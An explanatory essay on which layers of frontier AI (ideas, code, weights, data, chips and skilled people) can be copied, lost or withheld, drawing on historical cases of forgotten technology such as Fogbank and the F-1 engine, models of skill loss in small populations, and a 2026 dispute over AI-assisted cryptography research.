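# Which ingredients of frontier AI can be lost, copied or withheld: ideas, code, weights, data, chips and skilled people

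## What is a frontier AI system made of, and how can its layers be compared?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce a continuation of it. These models are neural networks, programs that process numbers through billions of simple multiplications and additions. Companies turn them into chatbots, programming tools and agents that work through long tasks on a computer. A developer needs methods, software, data, many specialised chips and people who can make all of it work together to build one. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves.

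Frontier AI has six layers: ideas, code, weights, data, chips and skilled people. A war, a ban or thirty years of neglect would affect these layers very differently. A weights file fits on a portable drive, but only a few companies can make the chips that run it, and the engineers who trained it will eventually retire. To judge whether frontier AI could disappear, or whether a government could keep it from a rival or stop its development for decades, we therefore have to look at each layer separately.

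### From a published method to a working model

The developers of the strongest models publish too little for an outsider to trace fully how they were made. Even the best freely downloadable models typically come as weights without the data, code and recipes behind them, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Swiss public model. Anyone may download and run these "open-weight" models, but not necessarily retrace how they were made. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, is a better example. It was never at the frontier, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of its development. The largest version has 32 billion weights.

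In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer, a neural network design in which the processing of each word can draw directly on the words around it. Olmo 3 uses a variant that draws only on earlier words. It also adds a later refinement that limits most of the network to the most recent 4,096 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), which reduces the computation needed for long documents. The layer of ideas consists of such methods, which specify what to compute, whether they are published in a journal or kept in a company's private notes.

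Code makes a machine carry out the calculation. Ettinger and colleagues wrote their own training software, OLMo-core, on top of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library. Such software divides the calculation among hundreds of chips, saves the state of the run at intervals and resumes it after a crash. Better software makes training faster, and theirs reached about 41 percent of the chips' theoretical peak speed in the 32-billion-weight run. The alternatives vary greatly in size. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, lists one framework with 269,000 lines of code and another with 9,000.

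The team trained the model on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, program code and other text, selected from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. During training, the software repeatedly feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Any knowledge of chemistry or French grammar in the finished model comes from these corrections. Near the end, the team added a further 100 billion tokens, richer in mathematics, code and worked answers.

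All this ran on up to 1,024 H100s, Nvidia processors designed for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. About 56 days, including time lost to crashes, passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the reasoning version. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

Chips are hardware, and compute is the calculation they perform. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so training 32 billion weights on the main run's 5.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model afterwards, called inference, takes only about two operations per weight for each token. A thousand-token answer therefore needs some 64 trillion FLOP, and the training run equals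 about sixteen billion such answers. An organisation with far too few chips to train a model may therefore have plenty to run one.

Skilled people are another ingredient, and 67 of them signed the paper. Their judgment mattered in post-training, the stage after the main training that turns a predictor of text into a model that follows instructions and reasons in steps. Theory at this stage is "less developed", the team writes, so they ran it repeatedly with different settings. For one part, they had to judge which learning rates were worth trying (the learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights). They chose four, ran each on 256 chips for 36 hours, and then spent half a day deciding which result to keep.

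The resulting weights take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. They are the only layer that is a product of all the others, but a user can run them with some chips and a modest amount of code, without access to the training data or the 67 people.

### What documents carry and what they leave out

The most important distinction for the human layer is between explicit and tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes its definitions of the two from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who drew the distinction. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so a document or computer file can convey it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be. People acquire it by practice or from someone who already has it.

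Carrigan's example comes from Iran's uranium programme. Its engineers had the materials and plenty of information about building centrifuges, yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions per minute a trace of sweat is enough to destroy the rotor. Wearing fabric gloves solved the problem. The case is instructive partly because the missing knowledge, though unwritten, was easy to write down once someone had it. The engineers learned it by trial and error, which wrecked centrifuges and, Carrigan estimates, probably took some weeks.

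On a larger scale, MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how much work separated the idea of the atomic bomb from the bomb itself. The idea was essentially in place by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber lectured to the first recruits at the Los Alamos laboratory. A year earlier, the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, had supposed that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site provided for some forty people, and less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but MacKenzie attributes more of it to practical tasks that had looked simple beforehand, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles. Much of that effort was measurement and calculation that no one had yet done, and the results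 could be written up in reports. The growth in staff therefore reflects all the work of turning the idea into a bomb, and tacit skill was only part of that work.

Training language models also depends on practical experience. Hugging Face complains that published papers report what worked and omit the dead ends. Its engineers restarted the training of their own small model after a trillion tokens, and they call the craft "a learning-by-doing discipline". Xu and colleagues describe a more specific case from the training of Apertus 1.5, when throughput fell by roughly a factor of ten on 256 machines, but only when the run had resumed from a saved state. Engineers at the Swiss supercomputing centre traced the fault to a limit in the network software, and they found it sooner because they had chased a similar fault while training the previous model. They then turned what they had learned into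 code by building the fix into the centre's shared software, and they documented it publicly.

Hugging Face claims that "you probably only need two or three people" today to pretrain a model like Llama 3, Meta's flagship model of 2024. The movement of knowledge from people's heads into files probably explains this claim, which would otherwise seem to conflict with Hugging Face's complaint. The estimate covers only the main training run and assumes that the team has enough chips and a proven design that other people have already spent years debugging. It is hard to judge how far the estimate would hold for the largest current models, since their developers do not describe how they train them.

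### Copying, decay and denial

Three measures make the layers comparable.

Copyability is how cheap and quick it is to duplicate an ingredient, compared with making it the first time. A recipe is highly copyable: the cook may have spent years on it, and a guest can write it out in five minutes. Weights are much the same. The larger Apertus 1.5 model is a file of 132 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can transfer in under twenty minutes. The latest round of training behind it took about 1.5 million chip-hours, and that round only extended an earlier model. (A copy that also records the internal state of the training process, so that the run can resume exactly where it stopped, is nine times as large, which is still no great obstacle.)

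Perishability is how quickly an ingredient becomes unusable if nobody maintains, practises or replaces it. Even good bread goes stale within days, so a town that wants bread next month needs someone to keep baking.

The last measure is excludability, or how practical it is to deny someone an ingredient they want. Suppose bakeries need a licence for their ovens. An inspector can find the ovens, count them and seal their doors, but can't seal a recipe.

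How easily an ingredient can be copied, whether its owner can withhold it and how quickly it decays vary independently, so dividing ingredients into software and hardware is not enough to compare them. A secret weights file is easy to copy, but its owner can withhold it until someone steals or leaks it. After that, copies can spread easily. A chip is extremely hard to copy without an advanced factory, yet it decays slowly. Bread is easy to reproduce and goes stale within days. An owner's ability to withhold something can also change suddenly, as when a company publishes a method it had kept secret.

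The word "lost" is similarly confusing because people use it for situations with quite different remedies. An ingredient is forgotten when no adequate record survives and nobody remembers how to make it, so people would have to invent it again. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that even nuclear weapons could be forgotten in this way, which they called uninvention. Most of what outsiders lack in AI today is withheld. The weights of the strongest models exist and their developers run them every day, so others could obtain them within hours through a theft, a sale or a change of policy. An ingredient may also be available but useless without another, like weights without chips to run them, or centrifuge drawings in a workshop whose workers don't know they need gloves. An export ban therefore doesn't make anyone forget how to make an ingredient, and a complete archive of code is poor evidence that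 anyone alive could use it.

### Why compute came first

This way of comparing AI's ingredients comes mostly from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). They started with data, algorithms and compute, which the policy analyst Ben Buchanan had called the AI triad, and added the human talent that combines them. They then asked which of these a government could control, and chose compute because of four properties.

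Computing hardware is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in one place. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The hardware is also excludable, since whoever physically holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory. Finally, it comes from few suppliers. At the time of that estimate, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia held more than 90 percent of the market for the design of data-centre processors.

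Data, algorithms and talent are harder to control than compute. Any number of people can use the same dataset or algorithm at once, whereas two users cannot occupy the same chip capacity at the same time. Once a dataset or algorithm is public, deleting the original does not stop others from using it. Sastry and colleagues note that the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. Talent is hard to control because no one has a good measure of a researcher's ability, and because civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control where people work and what they think about. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties in their summary table. The only other "high" is for the concentration of the organisations that produce trained models.

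They admit that their focus on deep learning, the compute-hungry branch of AI, tilts the analysis towards compute. Supply chains also change, and a single copy of a finished model needs so few chips that they expect many deployments to escape notice. Algorithmic progress also weakens any fixed limit on chips, because it lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher (2026) develops this last point in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a study of how states might police a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI. He cites Barnett's analysis of the methods behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, an H100-equivalent being the capacity of one such chip. No known method of detection could reliably find every cluster of that size. But the benefits of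 some important methods appear only at large scale, so a shortage of chips would also slow research, though by how much is disputed.

The 2024 table is too coarse in two places to assess a restraint that has to last. It gives algorithms, which include source code, a single "low" for excludability, so a famous paper gets the same rating as a closely guarded trick. It gives trained models a single "medium", whether their weights are published or secret. Ideas therefore need to be separated from code, and weights need the same scrutiny as the inputs. The table's larger gap is that its four properties describe how governable an ingredient is now, not whether it will still work in twenty years if left alone.

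That suggests several questions about each layer. How much does a copy cost compared with the original, and how many copies are already out of reach? How long would it stay usable without maintenance, and who maintains it now? Who could withhold it from whom, and would withholding it still work after a single leak? If it were lost but the other layers survived, could people rebuild it from them, and how quickly?

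## When has technical know-how really been lost?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or technology, and nobody can put one back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments try to suppress the method and fail, because scientists work it out, leak it or discover it independently abroad. Bostrom expects that even if the survivors of the resulting wars forgot the method, people would rediscover it once they resumed nuclear research.

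He therefore accepts that a technique can be forgotten and denies only that it would stay forgotten. He even mentions technological regress as one way a dangerous period might end. Historical cases can show whether forgotten techniques return and how long that takes. They are less useful for testing his other point, that nobody can remove an invention on purpose, because nearly all known losses were accidents.

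The writer Kevin Kelly made a stronger claim in 2011, that no kind of technology has ever gone extinct worldwide. According to *Technically Lost*, a survey of vanished inventions on a history-of-technology blog, people tried to refute him with eight-track players, radium suppositories and the boarding bridges of Roman warships, but all of these turned out to survive somewhere. By Kelly's standard, though, a few enthusiasts are enough to keep a technology alive, and an organisation that needs a particular material by a particular date needs more than that.

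### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. Outside experts think that it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas, and that it sits between the two stages of the weapon. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and needed more Fogbank.

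By then the agency no longer knew how to make it. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The production buildings were gone too, apart from a pilot plant for small test quantities.

The agency recognised the risk and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to spend two years relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and consider an easier substitute. The builders of the new plant, Y-12's first manufacturing facility in thirty years, underestimated the preparations and argued with the agency over safety rules, and the plant opened about a year after its March 2005 target. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the agency moved the money to other warheads, and resumed only in part. The agency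 had dropped the substitute at the start because it was confident it could make a material it had made before. The Navy also preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way.

In March 2007 the final batches of new Fogbank turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Less than a third of this, $22 million, went on the production problems themselves. Another $23 million went on reviving the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant in Texas and its technicians ready during the delay.

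The Los Alamos laboratory later published the cause, which the military news site TWZ recounts in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but modern purification at the new plant removed more of an impurity than the old method had. This made the product worse, because the impurity subtly changed the material's structure and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody had known this, so nobody had documented or controlled the impurity. Once the team understood the problem, they worked out the right amount, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

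So the retired staff could not have told their successors what was wrong, because they had never known about the impurity either. They would still have helped a great deal with the rest of the process. The old plant had preserved the crucial step by repeating its usual routine, and the step was no longer protected once that routine stopped.

The agency may have mismanaged a difficult project more than it forgot how to make Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued in *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) that poor planning and managerial incompetence mattered at least as much as the missing expertise. The audit gives this view good support, since the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a commentary from a campaign group, goes further and concludes that recovering Fogbank had only required some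 emphasis on it. The agency denied having lost the recipe. Its answers, which the Center reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), conceded only that staff departures had complicated the work. Yet according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the agency also used the episode as an example of "lost knowledge".

All of them had something at stake. Advocates of a new warhead had cited Fogbank as evidence that the old ones could not be maintained indefinitely, and their opponents wanted it to be a temporary problem. Judging by the audit, bad management explains why the agency missed its deadline but not why the batches failed. If the plant had opened on time, the agency would presumably have run into the same impurity a year earlier, with time to deal with it. The management failures also involved know-how. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that "we did it before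 so we can do it again" is often a false assumption, and the agency relied on that assumption when it dropped the substitute.

The loss of Fogbank was therefore real but temporary. After deciding to restart production, the United States took eight years to make usable material, even though it had surviving records, a pilot plant, several national laboratories and a customer that badly wanted the product.

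### Blueprints, secrets and vanished ores

Better records would not always have solved the problem. NASA kept the design documents for the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, despite a legend that someone threw the blueprints away. But according to *Technically Lost*, engineers who returned to the engine in 2013 had to redesign almost all of it. Workers had built each F-1 by hand, with quirks that nobody wrote down. The designers had repeatedly tested and changed each part until it was good enough, and they never fully understood some of the engine's behaviour, including its unstable thrust. Many of the standard parts in the drawings had also gone out of production, and one bolt in the fuel pump assembly needed its own special tool. The engineers had the documents, the physical principles and surviving engines to measure, but lacked the practice and the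 suppliers. Continued use of the engine might have preserved either, but NASA had no use for it in the meantime.

The Byzantine Empire used Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, against enemy ships and guarded the recipe so closely that it was lost. Historians still argue about the composition and may never settle it, but later incendiary weapons worked as well or better, so the loss no longer limits what a military can do.

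Damascus steel, famous for its patterned blades, resembles Fogbank more closely. The ore used to make it contained traces of vanadium, molybdenum and chromium. The smiths can't have known this, because chemists only began identifying these elements in the late eighteenth century. A smith who followed the traditional method with ore from elsewhere could therefore get a different steel without knowing why. *Technically Lost* reports that metallurgists now understand the composition reasonably well but still can't reproduce the steel reliably, partly because the original ore has run out. Again, modern steels can do whatever the blades did.

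Roman builders used concrete around the Mediterranean, and the architect Vitruvius described a mixture of lime and volcanic ash that hardened under water. The craft was neither secret nor short of practitioners, but it lapsed when the large building projects that had sustained it ended. Researchers seem to have worked out only recently what made the concrete so durable. The written list of ingredients evidently left out much about how to combine them.

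The Royal Navy lost a cure for scurvy that it had made standard practice. The cure, based on citrus fruit, dates from 1747, and the navy had adopted it throughout the fleet by 1799. In 1860 it replaced lemon juice with a substitute that did not work, and the cure was not rediscovered until the early twentieth century. Many people in the navy had known the cure, and the navy kept good records and had a strong interest in healthy sailors. But nobody yet knew about vitamin C, so nobody could tell which property of lemon juice a substitute needed to have.

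### Can a population be too small to keep a skill?

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost important techniques because too few people knew them. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable members of this small, isolated group. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and without bows they could not hunt caribou. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island reached them and retaught them these skills. The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich use the episode to argue that intelligent people with a pressing need may still fail to reinvent what their grandparents knew.

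*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes a slower loss that did not involve an epidemic. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one site, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3:1 to 15:1 between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago, and then the bone tools disappeared. Fish bones also vanished from the island's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago. Henrich suggests that isolation left too few people learning from one another to maintain the harder skills.

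In Henrich's model, N people in each generation try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most fall short, and α (alpha) is the gap between the expert's skill and the most common result among learners. Luck, error and experiment spread the results out, and β (beta) measures that spread. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of exceptionally good outcomes. The average result is therefore higher than the most common one by βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577, so the average learner ends up α − βε below the expert.

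The expert, however, was well above average to begin with. On a Gumbel curve, the best of N people exceeds the average by roughly β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each generation thus gains β ln N by copying its best member and loses α − βε by copying imperfectly. The change in average skill z is the difference:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill stays level when this equals zero, which happens at a critical population of

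N* = e^(α/β − ε)

Below the critical population, N*, average skill declines even though everyone tries to learn from the best. The ratio α/β describes how hard the skill is to pass on, and each extra unit multiplies N* by about 2.7. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 620 people, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. Henrich estimates that the Tasmanian population fell from 5,000 to 2,000. On those numbers, the harder skill would have gone from slow improvement to decline, while the easier one kept improving. This fits his reading of the archaeology, in which basic stone tools got slightly better as more complicated equipment disappeared.

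Critics have disputed both the model's assumptions and the archaeology. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the Gumbel curve with a normal distribution, which has fewer extreme outcomes. A fall from 5,000 people to 2,000 still lowered the skill level the population could sustain, but it took a larger fall to cause the same loss. If learners chose whom to copy at random, no skill accumulated at any population size. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already covered this. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the critical population the same unless p is exactly zero. They also cite field studies in which foragers seek out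 the best hunters.

Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population plays a much smaller role under the economist Herbert Simon's definition of a complex skill, and that the available evidence can't settle which definition is right.

The Tasmanian record is also disputed. Henrich acknowledged that some of the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished, but he answered that his argument did not depend on fishing. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues challenged the wider case, partly with comparisons of living and recent peoples that found no significant link between census population and tool complexity. Henrich and colleagues responded that census population is the wrong measure, because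 the model concerns the number of people who exchange knowledge, and neighbouring groups often do. That is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the theory hard to test, since nobody can count who learned from whom in prehistoric Tasmania.

One laboratory experiment contradicted the simple version of this idea. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 students make paper planes in chains of eight generations. Each new participant saw the planes of one, two or four predecessors, with the same viewing time per plane. In the first generation, the best plane was better in larger groups, as Henrich's reasoning implies. But over the eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the chains with one predecessor, while the chains with two or four showed no reliable improvement. People in the larger groups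 still tended to copy the better planes but copied them less accurately, possibly because they had too much to keep in mind.

Participants in that experiment had to look at every plane, whereas in earlier experiments, in which larger groups did better, they could pick out the most successful example and ignore the rest. An apprentice choosing a master is closer to the earlier set-up. Eight rounds of folding paper, in groups of no more than four, are also weak evidence of whether 2,000 people could keep making bone tools. The result does show that having more practitioners helps only if learners can find the good ones and study them closely.

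The criticism still leaves a fairly modest claim, that a small community with no writing and no outside contact may gradually lose a hard-to-copy skill without anyone deciding to give it up. Industrial societies have writing and far larger populations, but they also divide work more finely. According to *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, a modelling study, specialised guilds may let a society support more complex skills but make those skills easier to lose, because each guild has fewer members than the society as a whole. Its example is the Norse settlement in Greenland, whose several thousand people may have been too few to sustain specialists once contact with other Norse communities dwindled. For a modern technology, the relevant population is likewise the people who practise a particular speciality, who may number only a few dozen in a country of millions.

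### Forgetting on the production line

Researchers can measure forgetting in factories, because factories record how many hours of labour each product takes. Those hours usually fall as workers gain experience. If the hours rise again after production pauses or slows, some of that experience has presumably been lost.

Linda Argote and colleagues applied this idea in 1990 to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They treated experience as a stock that grew with each ship and shrank by a fixed proportion each month. From the yards' output, they estimated that proportion at about a quarter. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have 3 percent of its experience left after a year. Peter Thompson later reanalysed the programme with fuller records and found much slower forgetting.

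The economist Lanier Benkard studied production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The labour needed to build each aircraft fell at first, then rose after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39 percent of its production experience a year. Some of the extra labour was due to a new version of the aircraft, because experience with the old one only partly carried over.

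The two original estimates are too far apart to give a general rate at which industrial skill decays. They also measure a milder loss than that of Fogbank. Lockheed could still build an airliner when its costs rose, and the shipyards never lost the ability to build ships. This kind of forgetting makes the next unit slower and more expensive to build, and a manufacturer that resumes work can relearn by building on the knowledge it still has.

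### What makes a loss likely, and what makes it last

Several conditions recur in these cases:

- **Few holders.** An epidemic or a wave of retirements can then remove most of the knowledge at once, as it did among the Polar Inuit and at Y-12.
- **Secrecy or poor records.** Both keep outsiders from preserving a copy. Greek fire is the extreme case.
- **Interrupted practice.** Skills that nobody wrote down last only as long as people use them or teach them.
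- **An ingredient that nobody knew mattered.** Neither records nor experts can pass on what they never contained, so a change of supplier or a cleaner process can destroy it unnoticed.
- **Vanished suppliers.** The F-1 needed parts that no one sold any more, and Damascus steel needed an ore that had run out.
- **No demand.** Without a customer, nobody pays for practice, spare parts or the work of recovery.

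One of these is rarely enough. Many people knew how to make Roman concrete, and its recipe was published, while NASA's archive did not make up for forty years without practice. *Technically Lost* notes that the combination can take effect quickly, and that some skills and industrial capacity faded little more than a decade after production stopped. For example, the decision to make more Fogbank came only eleven years after the last batch.

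Demand does most to determine whether a loss becomes permanent. The United States recovered Fogbank because it still wanted the material. When Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008, its precise chemistry was effectively lost, but enthusiasts wanted the film enough to develop a replacement. Nobody made a similar effort to recover Greek fire once other weapons could replace it. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Historians generally think that the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 spurred the Soviet programme, though the test itself did not provide a design. People trying to recover a lost technique know that it once worked, an advantage its inventors lacked, and they often have a surviving specimen or a partial record as well.

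Bostrom's expectation that useful knowledge will return therefore holds up well, at least for knowledge that someone still wants, but it gives little indication of how long the return will take. The Indus Valley civilisation had large-scale urban sanitation, and according to *Technically Lost*, nothing comparable appeared until the Romans, some 2,500 years later. Military inventors repeatedly forgot and reinvented devices such as the crossbow until the late eighteenth century. Modern recoveries have taken years, but they took place in rich societies with working laboratories, universities and supply chains. None of them shows what would happen if a technology disappeared along with those.

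The sample is also biased. A loss can enter the historical record only if a description, an object or a memory survives, and those same traces make recovery easier. The medieval Middle East had a printing industry that used tin plates from the ninth to the fourteenth century, but later generations forgot it, and historians only recently discovered that it had existed. Other techniques may have left no trace. But legends inflate the count, since some famous lost inventions, such as Archimedes' solar heat ray and the flexible glass of the Romans, probably never existed. *Technically Lost* lists only one technology that nobody has recovered or equalled, an electronic music machine called the Electronium. The list includes only losses that people noticed, so it can't show how rare permanent loss has been.

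## Can the ideas behind AI be forgotten or kept secret?

Unlike most forgotten techniques, the central ideas of frontier AI are well documented and widely practiced. The main ones behind language models are the transformer, next-token training and scaling laws, and each can be explained in a paragraph.

### The core, written down

The transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates every vector with information from the others. The program first multiplies each vector by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant one token is to another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The token then receives the average of the values, weighted by those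 shares. In symbols:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops long vectors from producing extreme scores. A layer does this several times in parallel, then passes each vector through a small conventional network. The design stacks dozens of these layers and adds a signal for word order. Vaswani and colleagues published it as *Attention Is All You Need* at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, whose papers are free to read online.

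In next-token training, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its error on one prediction, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The software averages the loss over many predictions and uses calculus to work out how to adjust each weight to reduce it. The text needs no labels, because the next token is already the answer. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described training a neural network this way in a 2003 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger model that could attempt a new task after a few examples in its prompt.

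Scaling laws predict how far the loss will fall as a developer spends more compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential version in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in 2022. The later paper uses the form

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other constants to many smaller runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since no one can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can work out which N and D give the lowest loss. Hoffmann's team concluded that the two should grow in step: a hundred times the compute pays for a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it. Both papers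 are free online.

A competent programmer could build a small working model from these paragraphs and an ordinary textbook. Building a frontier model takes a great deal more, but most of that is code, data, chips and skilled people rather than ideas.

### Too many copies to forget

The number of people who know these ideas has grown quickly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Using language models to check what the papers documented, it found that the share of experimental papers with both public code and public data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

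Good documentation does not guarantee that others can repeat the work. Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64 percent of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28 percent ten years earlier, but they did not rerun any experiments. They applied the success rates from an earlier study to the whole field. That study was a small sample of 22 papers, in which researchers had reproduced six of the seven that shared code and data and five of the fifteen that shared only data. A larger test that they cite is more relevant to ideas. Raff rewrote the algorithms of 255 papers from scratch and reproduced about 63 percent of them. A failure rate of more than a third would be more worrying for methods described in only one paper than for the transformer, because thousands of groups have started from it and any of them could correct a faulty description.

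AI research has had something like Fogbank's unnoticed impurity. Kaplan's team recommended training large models on too little text, and for about two years this was the best-known published rule. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how later researchers traced the error to small test models, a count of model weights that left some out, and the use of the same warm-up for every run (the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value). Outsiders could find the mistake because they had the paper and could run their own experiments, whereas Fogbank was secret.

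Demand is also strong, so the public core meets almost none of the conditions for a loss. It would be forgotten only if nearly every digital and printed copy were destroyed and the people who had learned it then died. A ban on research could stop people from adding to this core but hardly remove it.

### What the laboratories withhold

Frontier laboratories also have methods they do not publish, such as how they mix training data, which settings work in very large runs, and how they do much of their post-training. Far fewer people know these methods, and a company can withhold them for as long as its staff keep quiet and its computers stay secure.

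Companies seem to be disclosing less than they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may be due to new criteria and the addition of new companies, but some firms did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that publish their weights are not necessarily open about their methods either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30.

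The index covers everything from energy use to customer policies, so it is an imperfect guide to whether companies publish their methods. Conference papers are a more direct measure, and they show a smaller change. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), the industry-funded share of AI research grew from less than 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020, and has since fallen by 14 percent. Companies evidently still publish a good deal, but they can leave out how they built their best model.

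Outsiders struggle to measure how long such secrets last because they usually learn of a method only after someone has published it. Reasoning models are one example with known dates. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering, and revealed little about the training. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a model with similar scores, and described how it had trained it. OpenAI had presumably had its own method for more than those four months. DeepSeek's method may have differed from OpenAI's, but that hardly mattered to anyone who wanted a reasoning model.

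### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In a current dispute, a government is trying to help companies keep ideas secret. A few American companies hold the ideas, which AI models helped to find. The ideas concern the mathematics of encryption rather than methods for building AI.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the matter had been developing in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which eavesdrops and breaks codes for the American government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

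VandeHei could not tell whether every company had complied. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research had nearly stopped in November. They also said the NSA was considering stricter rules, which might require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and might give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

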